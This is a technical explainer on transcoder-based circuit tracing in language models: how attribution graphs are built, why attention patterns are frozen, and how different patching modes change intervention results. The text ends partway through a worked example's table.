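# Attention and feature pathways in transcoder-based circuit analysis of language models

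## What do transcoders replace in a language model, and what do they leave to attention?

A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate one kind of component in a transformer language model, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), using units that are easier for people to read than the originals. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute, use transcoders to trace circuits, the internal steps that lead from a prompt to an output. Transformers also contain attention, which transcoders leave unchanged, so how much a transcoder circuit can explain depends on how the MLPs and attention work together.

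### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each at a numbered position. It turns each token into a vector and keeps one running vector per position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers wrote. In most models, a layer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax then exponentiates the logits and scales the results to sum to one, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

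The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, which are its neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. Information moves between positions only through attention.

An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Leaving aside biases, normalisation and a scaling constant, a head's output at position $t$ is

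$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(x_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_s\right)$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$. The vector $W_Q x_t$ is the query of the position that receives information, $W_K x_s$ is the key of a position that might supply it, and their dot product is the attention score. The softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern $A$, the share that position $t$ draws from each position up to and including itself. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make up the QK circuit, which settles where the head attends. $W_O$ and $W_V$ make up the OV circuit, which settles what the head copies from a position once it attends there.

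Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, each head is a linear function of the residual stream, so its output can be split exactly into contributions from earlier components. The heads are not linear in the first run, because the attention score multiplies two residual streams together and the softmax then normalizes the scores so that the weights across positions sum to one.

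A well-studied example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position, where the induction head uses it in its keys. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that these heads do more than repeat sequences literally and play a major part in how large models adapt to their context. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type, which copies whole lexical units and works in parallel with the token-by-token type. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

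### Why single neurons are hard to read

Freezing attention patterns makes attention tractable, but it doesn't simplify the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so an analyst would have to work out what each neuron represents, and Elhage and colleagues had little success with that. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the usual explanation that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. They add that neurons are often non-zero, which makes it hard to say when one is "on".

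A sparse dictionary is a way around this. It takes in an activation vector $h$ with $d$ entries and computes

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The function $f$ keeps the entries of $z$ from going negative. The simplest choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, often 32 times longer or more. Training pushes $\tilde h'$ toward a target vector while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Its row in the encoder matrix is the direction that activates it, and its column in the decoder matrix is the direction it adds to the output when active. To label a feature, researchers run the dictionary over a large body of text and look at the passages that activate the feature most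 strongly. Researchers have not settled how best to judge these labels.

The choice of target separates the main kinds of dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs its own input, so it shows which features are present at some point in the model. A per-layer transcoder receives the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output, so it offers a readable substitute for the computation in between. With $x$ as the MLP's input and $TC(x)$ as the transcoder's output, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

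$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

in which the second term penalises activity and $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes further. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

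$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. They found that this greatly simplifies the resulting circuits. The price is a harder training job, one that open-source libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) aim to make manageable.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 open-source transcoders and reports many features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" account for roughly half of all feature activity. Judged only by their strongest activations, neurons were about as readable as transcoder features, but they were noticeably less readable across the full range of activations. Transcoders were also clearly better at capturing very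 specific concepts. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature had the phrase in its top example 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. The case for using transcoders instead of neurons therefore seems solid for fine-grained concepts, but weaker in late layers than earlier work assumed.

### Three routes from one feature to another

Once the transcoders are trained, one can run the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a CLT and let the attention layers operate as usual. Queries, keys, patterns and copied content all still come from the original model's weights. (Researchers have also built sparse replacements for attention, but the standard method does without them.)

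A model's behaviour doesn't divide cleanly between features and attention. A transcoder feature reads and writes at a single position, so every influence between features at different positions passes through attention, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Even between features at the same position, only some of the influence is direct, because a head can also attend to the position it is writing to.

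A feature $i$ with activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ can affect a later-layer feature $j$ with encoder direction $e_j$ in three ways.

If both sit at the same position, $i$ can act directly along the residual stream. The input to $j$ is the dot product of $e_j$ with the stream, and the stream is a sum that includes $z_i d_i$, so the direct contribution is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt, since the dot product is fixed by the trained weights. Dunefsky and colleagues regard this split as the main advantage of transcoders over SAEs. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the strength of a connection depends on the MLP's nonlinearity, so it changes from one input to the next. Their example is an SAE feature for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later feature on one prompt. From that prompt alone, one cannot tell whether English surnames would also help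 to activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature could fire on other prompts without the later feature activating.

The OV circuit of a head provides another route. Suppose $i$ is active at position $s$ and $j$ at position $t$. The head copies part of what $i$ wrote, in proportion to the attention weight, and the contribution becomes

$$A_{t,s}\; z_i\,\left(e_j^{\top} W_O W_V\, d_i\right)$$

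If we treat $A_{t,s}$ as a constant, this is also linear in $z_i$. Several heads may carry the same influence in parallel, and a head in one layer may pass content to a head in the next, so the full effect is a sum over many paths. Attribution graphs, which later work uses to map a single output, consist of effects along these two routes.

Finally, $i$ can change the attention pattern itself. Later heads compute their queries and keys from the residual stream, which includes what $i$ writes, so $i$ can shift their attention scores through the QK circuit. Suppose a head at the last position divides its attention between position 4, with a score of 2, and position 7, with a score of 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If a feature at the last position enters the query and adds 3 to the score of position 7, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the head copies mostly from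 position 7, where the feature wrote nothing. If an experimenter deletes the feature but holds the weights at 0.27 and 0.73, the head's output does not change, and the feature seems to have no influence through this head. If the model recomputes its attention after the deletion, the weights return to 0.88 and 0.12, and the head copies mostly from position 4 instead.

No fixed weight between $i$ and $j$ can describe that last kind of effect, because the effect's size depends on the scores of all the competing positions and on what those positions contain.

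Kamath and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A graph built with fixed attention patterns correctly shows a strong connection from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". This means that the model output "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but explaining why it attended to that word and not another requires looking at the QK circuit.

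Longer chains of influence can pass through both features and attention heads. A feature may be active only because a head supplied its input, and that head may have attended where it did because of other features. A large feature effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that the MLPs produced the result on their own, and a large attention effect is likewise weak evidence that attention did.

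### How the fixed pattern entered transcoder work

Others had proposed transcoders before Dunefsky and colleagues, under names such as "MLP stretchers", but had not explored them in detail. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT2-small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and built a circuit-finding method that uses them. The method starts from one feature, computes how much each earlier feature and attention head contributed to its activation, keeps the largest contributions, and repeats the procedure on those.

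"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" first checks that replacing SAEs with transcoders doesn't reduce interpretability or accuracy. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features were judged interpretable, a difference too small to favour either. On the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, transcoders matched or beat SAEs in all three models, although the learning rate had been tuned only for transcoders.

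In one case study, researchers tried to work out what a feature in GPT2-small responds to using only weights and activations, without reading any text that activates it. Tracing backwards, they found contributions from semicolon features at the current token, a year one token earlier, a surname one token before that, and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly confirmed this. Information about the surname and year reached the semicolon through attention heads, but the circuit doesn't explain why those heads attended to those positions.

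Their second main example concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a later year. Features for two-digit numbers in the first MLP act through one attention head in layer 9 on features in the layer 10 MLP, which raise the logits of later years. When the researchers switched off all but the most important units in that MLP, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the original performance, while matching this with neurons took many more of them. The advantage held only for fewer than 24 features. The 24th raised the logits of all the year tokens about equally and made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder performed worse than the original MLP. This example is also a mixed case, because MLP features compare the years using information that an attention head had to bring from an earlier position.

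Following Elhage and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues treated attention patterns as fixed, because earlier components affect a later feature through both the QK and the OV circuits, and the combined effect can be very nonlinear. They acknowledged that this hides how transcoder features help to shape those patterns, but argued that knowing what information a head takes from each token is extremely informative by itself. They named the computation of attention patterns as a promising direction for future work.

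The convention began with small models but is still used on larger ones. Ameisen and colleagues kept it for cross-layer transcoders. Hanna and colleagues, whose open-source library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, also kept it, and warn that the resulting circuits often miss features relevant to attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same library, with the same caveat that the direct effects between nodes are exact but omit the features' effects on attention patterns.

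## How is an attribution graph computed, and why are attention patterns held fixed?

An attribution graph maps how a model produced one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with an 18-layer research model that completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The three main paths in their graph start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each goes from features for the word, through features that promote its first letter in the right place, to a "say DAG" feature and the output.

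### A copy that is exact on one prompt

The procedure starts with an ordinary run of the model, which gives the residual stream, the attention patterns and the output of every MLP. Passing the residual stream through the transcoders then shows which features are active. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token. In a 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average is 235.

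The transcoders replace the MLPs, but they aren't accurate enough to reproduce the original model's behavior on their own. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with its best CLT, the most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model gets right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens wouldn't inflate the figure. Errors compound because a small error in one layer changes the input to the next.

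To remove the gap, the researchers add the errors back. At each layer $\ell$ and position $c$, they compute

$$e^{\ell}_c = y^{\ell}_c - \hat y^{\ell}_c$$

where $y$ is the MLP's true output and $\hat y$ is the transcoders' reconstruction of it. They then add $e$ to the reconstruction as a constant. The total equals the true MLP output by definition, so every later layer receives the input it received in the original run, and the logits come out identical. This is the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. On another prompt the stored errors would be wrong, and even on the right prompt an exact output doesn't guarantee that the copy uses the original's mechanism, a question for a later section.

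Each error vector becomes an error node in the graph. It has outgoing edges, because the missing part of the MLP's output affects later layers, but no incoming ones, because the features can't be used to explain where it came from. The explanation therefore stops at error nodes. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Haiku refuses an obfuscated request to write malware. Almost every node on the obfuscated words is an error node, so nobody can trace the refusal features back to their source. In a joint report from five organisations that replicated the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that there were often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

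The final change is to fix the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values. Most models divide the residual stream by a measure of its size, the denominator, before each layer reads it. That size depends on everything in the stream, so if the denominator were allowed to vary, the effect of each component would depend on all the others.

### The edge formula

The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, errors and output logits. A feature gets one node for each position where it is active, so an inactive feature gets none. Leaving out inactive features keeps the graph manageable, but it can hide part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" features which other features suppress when the model recognises the person in a question. A graph for such a question would not normally show the suppressed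 features, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers.

For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, the edge is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The factors follow the route from source to target:

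- $a_s$ is how active the source feature is on this prompt.
- $W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the decoder vector that the source adds to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the formula sums over all of those before the target. A per-layer transcoder needs only one term.
- $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that converts a vector written at the source's position into the resulting change at the target's input. The software computes it with "stop-gradients", which are instructions to treat the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs as constants.
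- $W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the target's encoder vector. Its dot product with whatever arrives gives the contribution to the target's pre-activation, the number that the feature's threshold then turns into an activation.

Stopping the gradient at the MLP outputs ensures that each edge includes only direct effects. If $s$ affects $t$ through a third feature, that influence appears as two consecutive edges, not as part of the edge from $s$ to $t$. For token and error nodes, the embedding or error vector replaces the activation and decoder vector. For the logit for a token, the target vector is the direction in the final residual stream that raises that token's score, minus the average of those directions over the vocabulary.

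To find the edges into a target node, the software injects the target's encoder vector as a gradient at the target's input and runs one backward pass through the frozen model, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes. It then takes the dot product of the gradient at each earlier node with that node's output. One pass gives every edge into the target, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features rather than the much larger number of feature pairs.

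### Why the sum is exact

With everything frozen, a feature's pre-activation $h_t$ is the sum of its incoming edges, apart from constant bias terms:

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

The residual stream at the target's input is the sum of a token embedding, the outputs of earlier MLPs and the outputs of earlier attention heads. The local replacement model splits each MLP output into active features plus an error. Each head's output is a weighted sum of earlier residual streams, multiplied by a constant matrix, and the weights are also constant because attention patterns are held fixed. Splitting those earlier streams in the same way, down to the first layer, leaves a sum of only embeddings, features and errors, each multiplied by fixed numbers. Taking the dot product with the target's encoder vector preserves this sum.

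This would not hold if the softmax recomputed the attention weights. Suppose a head can attend to two positions. At full attention, the first would add 10 to the target's pre-activation and the second would add nothing. The two positions score equally without a certain query feature, which adds 3 to the first position's score. With the feature active, the attention weight on the first position is 0.95, and the target receives 9.5.

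With the pattern frozen, the content at the first position gets credit for all 9.5, and the sum is exact. If the gradient also ran through the softmax, the calculation would credit the query feature and the key it matched with about 1.4 each for their effect on the pattern. The contributions would then add up to 12.2, although the target received only 9.5. The 1.4 would also underestimate the query feature's importance, because the gradient measures the local slope and the softmax curve is nearly flat at a weight of 0.95. Deleting the feature would lower the weight to 0.5 and reduce the target's input by 4.5.

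Freezing attention avoids both problems and gives every edge a definite meaning, which is the main reason for doing it.

### What an edge between positions contains

Influence between different positions travels through attention heads, and Ameisen and colleagues write the Jacobian as a sum over every possible path from source to target:

$$J = \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i$$

At each layer on a path, the step $\pi_i$ is either the identity matrix, which leaves the vector where it is, or one head's attention weight times its OV matrix, which moves the vector through that head. A path may use one head or several in sequence.

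The number of paths between two features grows quickly. If the features are at different positions with ten attention layers of eight heads each between them, there are 80 paths through a single head, plus 2,880 two-head chains for each position where a chain could stop on the way. The mathematics has a separate term for each path, but the standard method adds the terms together and displays only the total as an edge in the graph. An edge of 3 might come from one head that contributes 3, from thirty heads that contribute 0.1 each, or from one that contributes 5 and another that contributes −2. Readers therefore can't tell from the edge which heads carried the information.

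The graph also doesn't show why those heads attended where they did. The formula treats each recorded attention weight as a constant, so the graph has no nodes or edges for the computation that produced it. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly because it shapes attention patterns, but they can't confirm this with their method.

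The gap is more serious in their multiple-choice example, in which Haiku is asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865 and correctly answers "B". The graph traces the answer to the token "B" and a feature that fires on text following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers investigated further and found three features that fire on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial part. They think the features steer attention towards the correct option, but they call much of this account conjecture.

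Ameisen and colleagues say they chose case studies in which attention was not central, and that in many other cases leaving out attention made their graphs "essentially useless". Their published examples are therefore a poor guide to how often the method works on an arbitrary prompt. They suggest attributing attention scores to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, though this produces many more terms. Later work takes up that idea.

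### Pruning the graph and grouping its features

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to remove those that barely affect the output. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

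The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output logits, weighted by each logit's probability, and keeps the top nodes that account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the top edges that account for 98% of the total score. These defaults typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Because the algorithm uses absolute values, a strongly inhibiting feature ranks as high as a strongly exciting one.

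Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and set them by hand to keep the graphs readable. They give the results of four node thresholds for another acronym prompt (completeness, explained below, is a measure of how much of the computation the remaining nodes cover):

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
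| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Other studies use different thresholds. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps 80% of node influence but 95% of edge influence. The size of a published graph therefore depends partly on these settings, and a node may be missing only because it fell below the threshold.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter, D, matters here. Researchers merge such features into a labelled supernode. The edge between two supernodes is an average of the input that the target's features receive from the source's features, with more weight on target features that get most of their input from outside their own supernode.

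Ameisen and colleagues group the features by hand, because no automated method they tried produced all the groupings they needed. The labels also depend on judgement. On addition problems, where they could check every possible input, they found that a feature they had taken for a general "sum ends in 5" feature was specific to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels are probably less reliable in less structured domains, where no such check exists. The simple diagrams in papers also leave out features the researchers consider necessary but dull, such as those indicating that a prompt is a maths problem.

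### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores, both defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), measure how much of a graph runs through features as opposed to errors. Completeness is the fraction of each node's inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. Replacement is the fraction of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error node.

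Suppose an output gets a quarter of its input directly from a token and three quarters from one feature, which in turn gets half its input from the token and half from an error node. The error node accounts for 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 of the influence on the output, so the replacement score is 0.625. The completeness score is a weighted average of the fraction of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. That fraction is 1 for the output, which has a weight of 1, and 0.5 for the feature, which has a weight of 0.75, so the score is (1 + 0.375) / 1.75, or about 0.79.

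For one prompt, a sentence from patent correspondence, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores alongside graphs pruned at the default settings:

| Transcoder, 10 million features | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Completeness is nearly the same for cross-layer and per-layer graphs, so the large difference in replacement scores probably comes from path length. Each step back towards the prompt loses some influence to errors, and per-layer graphs need more steps because a concept that persists across layers appears as a new feature in each one. On a different prompt, asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps leave about 0.60, and if each keeps 78%, 3.7 steps leave about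 0.40. Both results are close to the reported replacement scores, but this is only a rough check because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* reports replacement of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, well above the figures in the table, but with different models and prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both scores rose with the length of a conversation, but did not establish why. Pruning also affects the scores, because the output of a deleted node then counts as error. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a variant of these scores, used on the website Neuronpedia, that gives credit only to features a researcher has placed in a group. A "completeness" of 0.8 can therefore refer to the full graph, a pruned graph or a hand-picked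 part of it.

Matching the model's output more closely doesn't necessarily raise the scores either. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's predictions, the divergence from those predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Neither score measures how well the graph explains attention patterns. Error nodes represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoders fail to reconstruct. The recorded attention weights enter the graph as constants, so neither score counts them as unexplained. A graph could score 1.0 on both measures and still contain no information about why the model attended to the right answer.

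### Tracing circuits in open models

Ameisen and colleagues worked on Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public. The open-source library circuit-tracer, by Hanna and colleagues, brings the method to open models. Given a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, the library computes the graph, prunes it and opens it in an interactive viewer for labelling and grouping. By default it traces back from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. It can also trace the difference between two logits, which helps explain why the model preferred one answer to another. Users can change feature values and rerun the model, and the next section compares the ways of doing so.

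The 2025 paper lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders for the Gemma and Llama models only. Earlier open-source work on feature circuits had only covered models with up to 2 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that attribution takes a minute or two for Qwen-3 14B when the graph is limited to the 7,500 most influential features.

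The library's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, now also lists a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS 20B and per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. According to Neuronpedia, which runs the tool in a web browser, a 2026 release can handle any model in the Transformers library once the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts.

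The user still needs transcoders for the model, and training them takes far more compute than computing a graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for 2 million features on a 2-billion-parameter model, and about 3,800 hours for 5 million features on a 9-billion-parameter model. These compute requirements help explain why many open studies use per-layer transcoders, even though cross-layer ones tend to give shorter paths and higher replacement scores.

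## What changes when attention is recomputed during an intervention?

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how the original model works. To test it, researchers change the value of one or more features, run the model again and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The result depends on which parts of the model they allow to respond. If they keep the attention patterns from the original run, the test, like the graph, leaves out any effect the intervention would have on those patterns. If they let the model recalculate its attention patterns, it may attend to different words, and features that were inactive may become active.

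### Three ways to patch a feature

Researchers call this kind of change a patch. The obvious way to patch a feature is to run the model normally and add the change in the feature's output at every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can count a cross-layer feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and part of the MLP activity at layer 3 responds to changes at layer 2. Patching layer 2 already changes layer 3, so patching layer 3 as well adds the same effect again.

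Direct-effects patching avoids the problem by holding every other MLP output, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values. The intervention's effect then travels only along the linear paths that make up the graph's edges, so it alters the inputs of later features but goes no further.

In constrained patching, the experimenter chooses a range of layers, computes in advance what each MLP output in that range should be with the feature changed, and clamps the outputs to those values. MLPs after the range can still respond to the change. If a feature reads at layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5, the patch may change the input to a feature at layer 3, but clamping the outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrites at least part of the consequences.

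The effect of a patch therefore depends on the choice of end layer. In the "DAG" example from the previous section, the "Analytics" features act on the output mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features at layer 13 and beyond. Extending the range past layer 13 clamps more of these intermediate features, so the patch loses its effect. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several end layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to find agreement with the graph.

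Iterative patching recomputes the features within the patched range of layers, one layer at a time, so the result includes indirect effects there too. But the replacement model has to encode and decode its features repeatedly, and the errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a particular edge because it limits indirect effects.

| Mode | MLP outputs | Attention patterns | Normalisation | What may respond |
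|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effects | Fixed, apart from the patch | Fixed | Fixed | Inputs to later features and logits |
| Constrained | Fixed within the range, free after it | Experimenter's choice | Experimenter's choice | Features after the range |
| Iterative | Recomputed from features within the range, free after it | Experimenter's choice | Experimenter's choice | Features within and after the range |

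Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments. Hanna and colleagues report that the circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained and direct-effects modes. The sample code in their paper specifies the prompt and the features to change, but not how to treat attention. "Iterative patching" therefore doesn't fully describe an experiment, since two people could use it with different attention settings and get different features.

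Freezing attention also makes part of the test easy to pass. Suppose that, according to a graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the score of a token. Ameisen and colleagues point out that suppressing A will almost inevitably reduce B, because with fixed attention patterns the edge between them is a fixed linear weight. If the patch ends at the layer where B reads its input, the reduction in B is guaranteed, so the real test is whether C and the token's score also fall.

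### Dallas and Spanish

Hanna and colleagues demonstrate their library with two experiments on Gemma-2 2B. In one, they ask the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph, built with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features, has a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". The graph for a matching prompt about Oakland has a group of "California" features.

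They then multiply the Texas features at the "Dallas" position by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The original value presumably comes from the Oakland prompt, since multiplying a feature that is off on the Dallas prompt would leave it at zero. They constrain the patch to layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the patched features to have an effect. The probability of "Austin" falls from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" becomes the most likely answer at 0.303.

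This is good evidence that the features can control which state's capital the model gives, but weaker evidence about the route the information takes. Information about the state has to travel from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, so attention must carry some of it. Hanna and colleagues don't say whether they froze the attention patterns, so we can't tell whether the heads copied different content from the same words or also changed where they attended.

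The other experiment starts from "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". The unmodified model continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". Using per-layer transcoders, the researchers set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original value at every position except the marker that begins the sequence, and continue to do so as the model generates text. The continuation becomes "basket for the Boston Celtics". They show one sampled continuation for each condition, so the example doesn't measure how often the effect occurs.

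Open-ended generation also makes it harder to freeze attention. Once the modified model generates a word that the original model didn't, the original run has no attention pattern for that word. The experimenter then has to run the original model on the new text to get one, or let the modified model compute its own.

### A worked example

A small invented circuit shows what the attention setting can change. One head at a later position attends to two earlier positions, A and B. Feature $f$ has activation 2 at A, and feature $g$ has activation 4 at B.

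Feature $f$ supplies content that the head can copy. It also enters A's key, where each unit of $f$ adds $(\ln 3)/2$ to A's attention score. With $f = 2$, A's score is $\ln 3$ and B's is 0. Since $e^{\ln 3} = 3$ and $e^0 = 1$, the softmax gives A a weight of 3/4 and B a weight of 1/4.

Two features at the later position read the head's output. Feature $T$ reads $f$, so its input is $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$. Feature $h$ reads $g$, so its input is $0.25 \times 4 = 1.0$. This is below its threshold of 1.5, so $h$ is off and doesn't appear in the attribution graph. Even if someone added $h$ by hand, it would have no edge from $f$, because $f$ writes nothing in the direction $h$ reads.

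If the experimenter deletes $f$ with attention frozen, A keeps its weight of 0.75 but contributes nothing to $T$, so the input to $T$ falls to 0. The input to $h$ remains 1.0 and $h$ stays off, as the graph predicts.

If the model recomputes attention, A's score falls to 0, the same as B's, and each position gets a weight of 0.5. The input to $T$ is still 0, but the head now copies twice as much from B, so the input to $h$ rises to $0.5 \times 4 = 2.0$, which is above the threshold. Feature $h$ is recruited by $f$, even though it receives no content from $f$.

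In the frozen run, attention still affected $T$ through the OV circuit. The input to $T$ fell from 1.5 to 0 because the head stopped delivering $f$'s content. Ameisen and colleagues found a real example in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. With attention patterns frozen, they suppressed features for the final digit 6, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The digit was at an earlier position, so its influence had to pass through attention. Comparing frozen with recomputed attention therefore isolates the QK circuit's response and can't measure attention's total contribution.

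Recomputing attention can also change the size of an effect that the graph does show. If the experimenter halves $f$ instead of deleting it, the graph predicts that the input to $T$ will halve to 0.75. When attention is recomputed, A's weight also drops to about 0.63, so the input to $T$ is about 0.63. The edge, which is exact when attention is frozen, no longer gives the exact effect.

### Separating the pattern from the content

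The pattern-mediated effect is the difference between the recomputed and frozen runs. It is $2.0 - 1.0 = 1.0$ for $h$'s input and $0 - 0 = 0$ for $T$'s. The new pattern removes nothing from $T$'s input here only because $f$'s content is already gone, so the zero does not show that the new pattern makes no difference to $T$ in general.

To show this, the experimenter does a fourth run, leaving $f$ at 2 and inserting only the attention weights from the run in which the model recomputed them.

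| Run | $f$ | Weights on A and B | Input to $T$ | Input to $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.0 (off) |
| $f$ deleted, attention frozen | 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 (off) |
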